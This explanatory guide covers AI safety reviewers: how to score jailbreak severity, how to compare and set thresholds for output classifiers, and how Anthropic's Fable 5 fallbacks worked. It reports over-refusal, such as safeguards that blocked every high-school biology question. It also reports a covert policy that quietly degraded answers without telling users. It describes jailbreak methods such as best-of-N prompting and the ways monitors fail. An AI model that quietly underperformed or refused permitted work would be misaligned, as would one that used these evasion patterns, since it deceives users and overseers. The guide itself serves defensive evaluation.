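According to Resilient Cyber, in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Some disguises will therefore always succeed, so an operator needs a way to decide which failures to fix first.

Anthropic has been developing a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale grades the technique that got past the safeguards, using four axes.

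In an invented case, a researcher spends four months looking for a way to disguise a request so that a chatbot will write an exploit for an unknown flaw in a widely used email server. The exploit works, and experts had no other way to get one. The disguise takes skilled prompting and dozens of attempts, and it fails on every other flaw the researcher tries. The researcher tells only the company.

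| Axis | What raises the score | The invented case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes an attacker further beyond existing tools | Expert-level exploit with severe consequences | 4 |
| Breadth | The technique works on more targets or kinds of attack | One flaw only | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs less skill and effort to use it | Skilled prompting and many attempts | 1 |
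| Discoverability | An attacker can get hold of the technique more easily | Months of specialist work, reported in confidence | 0 |

Three of these scores follow fairly clearly from Anthropic's draft. The top score for capability gain is 4, a technique that works on a single flaw gets 0 for breadth, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0 for discoverability. The 1 for ease of weaponization is a judgement, and another assessor might choose a different score. Ease of weaponization measures skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a technique can score high on one and low on the other.

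The scores add up to 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5, which determines a provisional level that assessors may raise but never lower. They have good reason to raise it here, because Anthropic mentions a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as grounds for doing so, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They could also raise it if the company had no quick way to block the disguise.

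If the researcher posted the technique online the next day, the score would change because discoverability would rise to its maximum, even though the model's behaviour would be the same. Mitchell describes an intermediate step for techniques that a standard red team (people hired to attack the system) could find. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that removes safeguards across many offensive tasks CJS-4, at the opposite end of the scale from the harmless tutorial example.

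The rule against lowering a level makes it harder for a company to minimize an embarrassing failure after the scoring. It also makes the scores themselves matter more, especially the one for capability gain, because a zero there ends the assessment, as in the present-day Log4Shell case. Outsiders should therefore check the company's choice of baseline first.

Adding the axis scores together also loses information. The invented case gets 5 with an expert-level exploit that only one researcher can obtain, but a modest trick that everyone knows could get the same total. The exploit calls for an urgent repair of the email server, while the trick calls for a better classifier. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that combining such factors into one indicator can obscure what each contributes, and recommends reporting them separately, which an operator can do by recording all four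 scores beside the level.

Some of the axes could be based on measurements. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on at least a set share of requests in a field such as explosives or cybersecurity. For some models and fields, no tested technique was that reliable. In those cases, the leaderboard estimates with 95% confidence that finding one, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. That cost would deter a curious teenager more than a ransomware gang. The figure also overstates the cost to someone who needs only one answer, because finding a jailbreak that works once is much cheaper than confirming that it works reliably.

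The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects that the scale leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak does less damage in a customer service chatbot than in an agent that controls a company's servers. The newsletter compares the draft to CVSS, the standard score for software flaws, which has the same gap. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS for a similar reason. An operator can use the CJS level to describe the technique and set its own repair deadline according to what the model can access.

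Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is reassuring about the worst kind of failure, but someone may still have found a high-severity jailbreak.

The scale would also misgrade many failures in other areas. If a disguised prompt gets an image generator to undress a classmate, the attacker gains almost nothing beyond what free nudifier sites already offer. Capability gain would be zero and scoring would stop at CJS-0, although the girl in the picture suffers the full harm. For harassment, private data and sexual deepfakes, a designer should replace the first axis with the harm to the person affected.

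## Choosing a reviewer and setting its threshold

After writing the checklist, the designer must choose a reviewer to apply it and decide how high the reviewer's confidence must be before it stops an output. Published comparisons often come from companies that sell reviewers, and many omit speed and price. Waibl and colleagues, none of whom sells a reviewer, built BELLS-O to measure detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost together. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including 23 systems that judged finished outputs.

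### How the leading reviewers compare

The output test consists of 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless pairs of a prompt and an answer. Almost every system judged the whole set five times. These five had the highest detection rates:

| Reviewer | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Delay per output | Cost per million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | Small general model | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $14 |
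| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Guard model | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $86 ($11 in batches) |
| GPT-5.2 | Large general model | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Downloadable general model | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard model | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $243 ($3 in batches) |

None of the differences in detection rate among the five reviewers was statistically significant, so a designer can choose between them using the other columns. In one run, Ministral 3B caught 44 harmful outputs that gpt-oss-120b missed, and missed 29 that gpt-oss-120b caught. Two equally good reviewers would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

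The median guard model was about five times as fast as the median general model. Part of that gap is network time, which the researchers counted for models they reached over the internet but not for those they ran themselves. Among the models they reached over the internet, guard models were still about three times as fast.

Some well-known reviewers did much worse. OpenAI's moderation service caught 69.9% of the harmful outputs, Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 82.3%, and the smallest ShieldGemma model caught 18.0%. Lakera Guard caught 93.9% but also flagged 14.0% of the harmless outputs.

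A system's score on prompts poorly predicts its score on outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6% of harmful prompts but 92.1% of harmful outputs, probably because a reviewer has less to guess when the harm is already in the answer. The ranking of systems changes again for disguised prompts, where most dedicated detectors raised far more false alarms than general models did.

The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the choice of model. Waibl and colleagues gave every general model a short instruction to classify the text as harmful or not. In a separate trial of prompts, GPT-5.2 was 93.9% accurate with that instruction and 86.1% accurate with a longer one written like a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate with the longer instruction, at 84.5% compared with 74.5%. The short instruction did well partly because the test contains only clear cases. A reviewer that has to distinguish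 a phishing template from a staff briefing needs the full rule, and the designer should test the wording on the model that will use it.

### Detection by kind of harm

A reviewer with a high overall score can still be weak on one kind of harm. The table shows detection rates for five of the ten categories in the output test, each with 100 harmful outputs.

| | Manipulation | Privacy | Sexual content | Cyber | Physical harm |
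|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 23 systems | 77.9% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 89.9% | 95.3% |
| Ministral 3B | 95.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 90.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.2% | 98.2% | 89.0% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 87.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 32.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 75.0% | 93.0% |

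Manipulation, which here includes scams, phishing and misinformation, is the hardest of the five categories to detect. OpenAI's moderation service missed about two-thirds of it, as expected, since it has no category for deception. An operator who uses that service needs a second reviewer for fraud. Small gaps in the table are less informative because, with 100 outputs per category, a measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from 83% to 94%.

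The sexual content column partly measures agreement with the researchers' policy. Their published example of a harmful output in this category is advice on staying unrecognised at a group sex event, which many operators would allow if only adults were involved. GPT-5 nano caught 67.0% of harmful outputs in this category, compared with 90.3% overall, but it may have applied a looser rule. The test uses only text, so it can't show whether a reviewer would stop a sexual deepfake.

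The privacy category has a similar limit. It covers doxxing, but its published example is advice on secretly reading someone's browsing data. A reviewer that recognises such advice can still let through a home address that looks like ordinary text.

### Why real outputs are harder

An uncensored model, instructed to "prioritise harm above relevance", wrote every harmful answer in the test. A second model then reworded the answers and removed some of the remaining caveats. Real harmful outputs are often less blatant. One researcher read 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs to check their quality, and nobody measured whether different people would label them the same way. Almost all the text is in English.

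The harmless half is easy too, because the researchers left out borderline cases. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless outputs, even in strict mode, which counts outputs it labels "controversial" as harmful. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow presenting its own guard model, reports that Qwen3Guard in strict mode flagged 18% of the harmless items in a pool of public test sets. Both figures can be right, since the public sets include harmless questions chosen because they sound dangerous, and their labels follow several policies.

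In loose mode, Qwen3Guard lets controversial content through. Its false-positive rate on the public sets fell to 9%, but its detection rate also fell, from 94% to 87% on those sets and from 95.8% to 88.8% on BELLS-O outputs. A designer who looked only at BELLS-O would see no reason to use loose mode, because strict mode appears to have no drawback there.

### What the error rates mean for a million outputs

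Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are in fact harmful, depends on how common harm is. If a share *π* of outputs is harmful, and the reviewer has detection rate *D* and false-positive rate *F*, then

precision = *πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs and one in 1,000 is harmful. There are then 1,000 harmful outputs and 999,000 harmless ones.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Ministral 3B |
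|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs caught | 946 | 961 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 54 | 39 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 1,998 | 68,931 |
| Precision | 32% | 1.4% |

Ministral catches 15 more harmful outputs and flags almost 67,000 more harmless ones. It costs $93 less per million outputs, but if a person spends a minute on each flag, checking its flags takes about 1,165 hours instead of 49. When people check the flags, the false-positive rate matters far more than the price of the model.

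The same reviewer has much higher precision on a service that attracts more abuse. If one output in 100 were harmful, gpt-oss-120b would have a precision of 83%. A vendor can therefore advertise high precision by testing on a set in which half the outputs are harmful.

These calculations treat the measured rates as exact, but 300 harmless outputs are too few to justify that. A reviewer with a true false-positive rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging none of the 300, so a perfect score can't rule out a true rate of about 1%. Waibl and colleagues use a slightly different method and put the upper limit at 1.3%. At a rate of 1%, Qwen3Guard would flag 9,990 harmless outputs in the million, and its precision would be about 9% instead of 100%.

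The figure for gpt-oss-120b is just as uncertain. Its 0.2% false alarm rate comes from an average of less than one flagged output per run. The 95% interval extends from 0.1% to 1.9%, so its precision in the example could be anywhere from about 5% to 49%. Repeating the test on the same 300 outputs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having so few different outputs. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a designer needs about 3,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms.

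### A separate threshold for each harm

Many reviewers return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system withholds the output. The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an output is harmful, *M* the cost of missing a harmful output and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Delivering the output has an expected cost of *pM*, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. Withholding is better when

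*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

Suppose a false alarm on a private message does 1 unit of harm, because the user is annoyed and has to rewrite it. The operator judges that delivering a threat to a named person does 49 units of harm and delivering an ordinary insult does 3. The threshold for withholding a message is then 1/50, or 2%, for threats and 1/4, or 25%, for insults. If the reviewer estimates a 10% chance that a message is a threat, the system withholds it, but at the same estimate for an insult, the system delivers it.

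Few operators can put a number on the harm a threat does, but they can more easily say how many harmless messages they would withhold to stop one threat. An answer of 49 gives the same threshold. False alarms harm the user and misses harm the victim, so the operator shouldn't consider only its own losses. Adding a deliberate safety margin, like the one around Fable 5, means lowering the threshold.

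The formula needs a real probability, and a raw score usually isn't one. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities on a test set in which half the outputs are threats, but only one message in 1,000 is a threat in real use. The odds that a message with a given score is a threat are then 999 times lower in real use than on the test set. A threshold of 2% in real use, or odds of 1 to 49, corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 on the test set, which is a score of about 95%. An operator who set the score threshold at 2% would withhold many harmless messages.

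Weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm can also help to choose between reviewers. In the example with a million outputs, Ministral 3B has 15 fewer misses but 66,933 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if one miss is worse than about 4,460 false alarms.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a related method at Google DeepMind to set thresholds for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates on several sets of prompts. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2.

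Those weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so the heavier weight on false positives doesn't mean Google cared more about annoyed users than about attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the false-positive rate should count about ten times as much as the miss rate, which is the ratio Google used. The low weight on security questions means Google accepted more false alarms for people who ask about hacking for good reasons.

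An operator that can't agree on how to weigh missed misuse against false flags can instead fix the share of ordinary traffic it will flag. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Two systems set this way later refused less than 0.1% of live traffic, but one refused about twice as much as the other, so the threshold needs to be checked again after launch. This method limits the burden on users but doesn't measure how much harm gets through.

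A general model that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" has no threshold to adjust. The operator can prompt it for a severity level or a probability, or reword the rule, and then measure both error rates again.

### One reviewer or two

A single reviewer is easier to test and audit. A strong one can be too slow or expensive to run on every output, so many systems put a cheap check first and send only some outputs to the stronger reviewer. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per output, the strong one costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of outputs goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

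*c*₁ + *ec*₂

In an intermediate version of Anthropic's system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent it about 10% of traffic. The pair therefore used about 43% as much compute as running the second on everything, mostly for the first stage. Replacing the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute, removed most of that 43%.

Two stages can also cost more than one. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) is about sending easy questions to cheaper models, but its cost condition also fits reviewers. If the first check costs *c*₁ per output and the second costs *c*₂, the first must settle at least *c*₁/*c*₂ of outputs for the two stages to cost no more than the second alone. For example, a first check that costs a third as much as the second must settle at least a third of outputs. That share can drift after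 launch, so the operator has to keep measuring it.

In the simplest two-stage design, the second reviewer checks only the outputs that the first one flags. If the first flags 98% of harmful outputs and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. The first threshold should therefore be low, since a false alarm at that stage only leads to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did, which would be a serious fault in a reviewer working alone.

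Kramár and colleagues use a cheap probe to pass prompts with very low scores and block those with very high scores, and they send the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a combination costing roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt made fewer errors than Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash helped only up to a point, after which the results got worse. The error bars were wide and the test covered only cyber prompts, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

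The width of the uncertain band needs testing too. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that a wider band generally takes more compute and misses less. On four of five test sets, though, widening it barely changed accuracy. On the fifth, a toxic-text test set with a threshold of 0.15 instead of about 0.5, the wider band sent most samples to the slowest stage and raised the average delay from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

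A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the probe and a separate classifier gave less similar scores than two separate classifiers did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Two guard models trained on the same examples may fail on the same outputs, in which case the second adds little protection.

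### Building a local test set

Public tests can produce a shortlist, but to make the final choice the operator needs to test reviewers on outputs from its own service, labelled under its own rules. The test should include matched pairs of outputs that differ only in the deciding fact, such as whose phone a tracker is on. The operator should count a pair as correct only if the reviewer judges both outputs correctly. A reviewer that flags everything would then get half of the paired outputs right but none of the pairs.

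Borderline harmless outputs need a separate score, because an average over mostly easy cases hides the reviewer's mistakes on them. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary traffic but 14.09% of those questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 0.2% and 6.71%. Kramár and colleagues also wrote long conversations about security that never turn malicious, to test whether a reviewer wrongly flags them as the discussion continues.

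At least two people should label each output without seeing the other's answer. Their raw agreement can mislead when most outputs are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two people agree on 92% of outputs and each calls 5% of them harmful. They would agree on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²) by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.16. If each had called half the outputs harmful, the same 92% would give a kappa of 0.84. A low kappa usually means that the rule is unclear and needs rewriting, since changing the threshold won't make it clearer.

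Language models can help with labelling, but agreement between them doesn't show that the labels are right. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models gave the same label to 92.0% of 2,490 prompts. A pair from different companies agreed on 75.9% of another 399 items. Because the items differed, the figures don't prove that related models tend to make the same mistakes, but a designer who uses two models should choose them from different families and have people check a sample.

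A designer can't use the same outputs to set a threshold and to measure how well it works, because the threshold has already been fitted to them. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on ordinary traffic unrelated to coding, then tested them on coding prompts. In a local test, a designer can similarly set the threshold on one month's outputs and test it on the next month's. Random samples also contain few harmful outputs. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the designer has to read about 100,000 to find 100. Picking extra outputs with high scores is quicker, as long as the designer weights them back to their real share of all outputs before calculating precision.

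The test needs repeating even if nobody changes the reviewer. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with those from a run about six months earlier. Lakera Guard's detection rate on outputs had risen by 7.8 points and its false-positive rate on prompts had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the company updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate on prompts had fallen by 4.3 points although its version name hadn't changed, and they couldn't find out why.

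### When the reviewer recognises the writer

In the first run of BELLS-O on prompts, Ministral 3B caught about 97% of the harmful ones and won by a wide margin. The researchers were suspicious because another Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. They had a model that wasn't in the test reword those 380, and Ministral's score fell to about 94%. No other reviewer's score changed much. The three-point drop means Ministral caught about 33 fewer prompts, or roughly 9% of the reworded ones.

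The researchers concluded that Ministral had picked up on statistical patterns in the writing of Mistral, a related model. No model had written any of the harmless prompts, so a reviewer could do well by treating Mistral's style as a sign of harm. In the output set, the same model also wrote the harmless answers, so style is a weaker clue. But that set has no human-written answers for comparison, and the researchers only assume that rewording removed the clue. Ministral's narrow lead on outputs is therefore somewhat doubtful.

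They also ran a small experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one harmless story about a boy on a bicycle right after summarising atomic weapons, and another in a fresh conversation. When they asked a new copy of the model which story seemed more threatening, it chose the first. It made the corresponding choice in all ten scenarios they tried, but did no better than chance when the earlier subject was bananas. The effect was weaker in Sonnet 4.6 and didn't reliably appear in other model families.

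A designer who uses a model to write test outputs should therefore choose one unrelated to any candidate reviewer and have it write both the harmful and the harmless outputs. Using a related model to select examples may cause a similar problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped choose the machine-written prompts in BELLS-O, and the two Claude reviewers did 12 to 20 points better on those prompts than on the others, a larger gap than for any other system.

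### Benchmarks of unnecessary refusal

Researchers have mostly studied false alarms as "over-refusal", when a model refuses a harmless request that sounds harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Two common tests are XSTest and OR-Bench. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. A language model sorts each reply into direct answer, direct refusal or indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count against the model being tested.

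The older over-refusal tests no longer separate good models from better ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* reports running prompts from ten public collections through six models, in almost 46,000 conversations, and finding these tests close to saturated. Newer tests in other media still show large differences. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which uses spoken requests, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless ones and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Changing the system prompt noticeably changed the refusal rates, so an operator should run such a test with its own system prompt.

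The tests also define refusal differently. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores replies from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a refusal that also blocks safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. A safe completion, which declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative, gets a 2, though a test with only two outcomes might count it as a failure. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) tells its AI judge in advance that the request is harmless. Nothing prompts the judge to check that label, so a model that rightly refuses a mislabelled request loses a point.

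Most of these tests score the model that answers, but a test of an output reviewer has to supply answers to judge. XSTest-Response provides 446 pairs of prompts and answers. According to *AprielGuard*, Qwen3Guard scored 94% F1 on it in loose mode and 92% in strict mode. Designers can make their own version by having the production model answer harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a nurse's question about fatal doses, and counting how many answers the reviewer blocks.

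## Acting on a flag and correcting mistakes

When a reviewer flags an output, the system's simplest response is to refuse, but refusing treats an email with one unnecessary phone number the same way as a plan for stalking a former partner.

### Choosing an action

If the reviewer is only slightly suspicious and the possible harm is small, the operator can allow the output and keep the flag for later study. A warning makes sense when the user is the person at risk, for example when removing a tracking app may alert whoever installed it. A warning does little to protect other people, because the user can delete it.

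Redaction works when the problem is a single detail that can be removed, such as a house number in a news summary. When the problem affects the whole text, the model can rewrite it, but the reviewer then has to check the new version, which may still contain a threat in more polite language.

Fallback, which hands the request to a weaker model, is only useful if the harm depends on the stronger model's abilities. A weaker model may be unable to exploit an obscure software flaw, but almost any model can write a death threat, so the system should refuse that request and offer a safe alternative. Human review takes longer, so it suits cases where wrongly blocking an output and wrongly allowing it would both be serious.

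Restricting an account is appropriate after repeated misuse or one very serious act. Reporting to the authorities is justified when someone appears to be in real danger or the law requires it.

| Worst plausible harm | Weak suspicion | Probably breaks a rule | Almost certainly breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a rude message | Allow | Allow, and suggest a calmer version | Rewrite |
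| Serious, such as a phishing template or a private address | Allow with a warning, or redact | Redact, rewrite or fall back | Refuse; restrict the account if it keeps happening |
| Grave, such as a threat to kill or an attack on a live system | Withhold until a person decides | Refuse; a person checks the account | Refuse; suspend the account; tell the authorities if someone is in danger |

Suspected sexual images of children don't belong in this table, because they need their own legal procedure.

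Suppose a user asks for a note to a neighbour, and the chatbot writes, "You start your car at six every morning and wake the whole building. Do it again and you'll regret it." The last sentence could be a threat to complain to the landlord or a threat of a beating. The time explains why the user is annoyed, but it would also help someone lie in wait for the neighbour. The suspicion is weak, but the worst plausible harm is grave, so the system withholds the note until a person reviews it. Meanwhile, it can offer a version that ends "Do it again and I'll complain to the landlord."

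If the user accepts that version, the reviewer can close the case in seconds. If the user answers that the neighbour needs a scare, the original note is probably a threat, so the system refuses to deliver it and the reviewer reads the rest of the conversation. If the user then writes that they'll be waiting by the car tomorrow with a bat, the operator should suspend the account and call the police.

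### Fallback on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has documented in unusual detail how flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 fall back to other models. Classifiers look for requests about offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of leading AI models, as well as distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. At launch in June, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic now sends requests about biology and AI development to the newer Opus 5 and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. Neither model answers attempts to extract Fable 5's reasoning.

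In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then, the flagged request may trigger another fallback because it is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves.

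Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions, but that average includes many people who never ask about biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test in June, gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. The safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 of 15 on virology and none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the true block rate for high-school biology could have been as low as about 82%, but even at that rate the safeguards would have blocked a biology student's questions most of the time.

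### The safeguard users couldn't see

Anthropic originally treated requests about AI development differently from those on the other subjects. Fable 5 still answered them, but the system deliberately made the answers less useful without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

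Critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

In Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explains that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

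Even if the hidden safeguard made fewer mistakes, each one could waste far more of a user's time. An engineer who gets a refusal can try another tool within minutes, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer may build on it for days. If a hidden mistake wastes ten hours and a visible one wastes ten minutes, the hidden safeguard has to make one-sixtieth as many mistakes to waste the same total time. Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways to check whether the safeguard was as narrow as intended.

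### Trouble for independent testers

Visible fallback also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several testing organisations handled this. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and included those answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second, which moved it from second place to 94th. Its overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

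On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards diverted about 35% of tasks from Fable to Opus, sometimes partway through. The coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers who read only the answers could credit Fable with Opus's work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone and 17.6% on diverted tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole gap.

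Both ways of scoring are useful, because a customer choosing a product wants to know how well the whole system works, while a researcher studying Fable wants only Fable's answers. A tester can serve both by publishing the two scores, the share of tasks that fell back, and the test date. The date matters because Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model.

### Thirty days of stored conversations

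Some testers did not test Fable 5 at all because of a data retention rule introduced with it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept all prompts and outputs from models of this class for 30 days since June 9. The rule mainly affected organisations whose contracts had let them use Claude without having their data stored. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because it didn't want to hand over its private questions.

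Anthropic needs the stored data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. The successful version may look normal on its own, but a reviewer that can also see the failed attempts has good reason to stop the account.

By default, no one at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The Batch's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed its specific criteria for calling content unsafe. Besides interrupting a conversation, a false positive can therefore expose a company's confidential text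 to a reviewer and keep it on file long after the 30 days.

In September Anthropic announced an alternative for businesses. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts while automated systems scan it for misuse. The flags go to the customer's staff, who may already have clearance to read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to provide the staff to review the alerts.

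This arrangement suits a bank worried about stolen passwords or a dishonest employee. It would work badly if the customer were a front for fraud, because the alerts would go to the fraudsters. Live classifiers would still check each request, but nobody outside the customer's company would have to read the alerts about longer patterns. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule was still the default for Fable 5.2 in November, although eligible customers can use the model without storage until they get the new system.

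### The August revision of the biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

For the revision announced on August 7, Anthropic first rewrote the written rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Fable now handles many more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, unless the user works for an organisation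 with verified access.

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, defines the figure more narrowly, as the drop since launch in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

These two definitions can give quite different results. Suppose that 80 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch came from elementary questions and 20 from research, and that the update reduced only the elementary ones, by 85%. That would leave 12 elementary fallbacks, so the total would fall from 100 to 32, or by 68%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) left out the qualification and reported 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", but a virologist wouldn't see a reduction that large.

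An 85% cut could also leave a high false-positive rate. If the safeguards blocked every elementary question at launch, as the small exam test suggests, they would still block about one in seven after the cut. As with the later cut in cybersecurity blocks, only detection rates would show whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to act. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

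### How operators find their mistakes

Users are good at noticing wrongful blocks. Anthropic's apps let them report one through "Send feedback", and the company uses these reports to narrow its safeguards. But improving a later classifier doesn't help the user who sent the report, so an appeal should produce a new decision on the same case. A second, stronger AI reviewer may be enough for a blocked paragraph, but an account suspension should be reviewed by a person who had no part in the original decision. That person needs to see the output, the rule that applied and the user's explanation.

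User complaints give a one-sided picture because someone who got the phishing template they wanted has no reason to complain. Operators also need reports from victims, such as a woman who finds a fake nude of herself, and from researchers who look for weaknesses. Anthropic, for example, opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks after the June bypass of Fable 5.

Checking only flagged outputs can't show what the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewers at two services each flag 1,000 outputs, and people confirm that 800 of each 1,000 are harmful. Both reviewers have a precision of 80%. If the first missed 50 harmful outputs, its detection rate is 800/850, or 94%. If the second missed 5,000, its detection rate is 800/5,800, or 14%. The people checking the flags would see no difference, because the missed outputs were all allowed.

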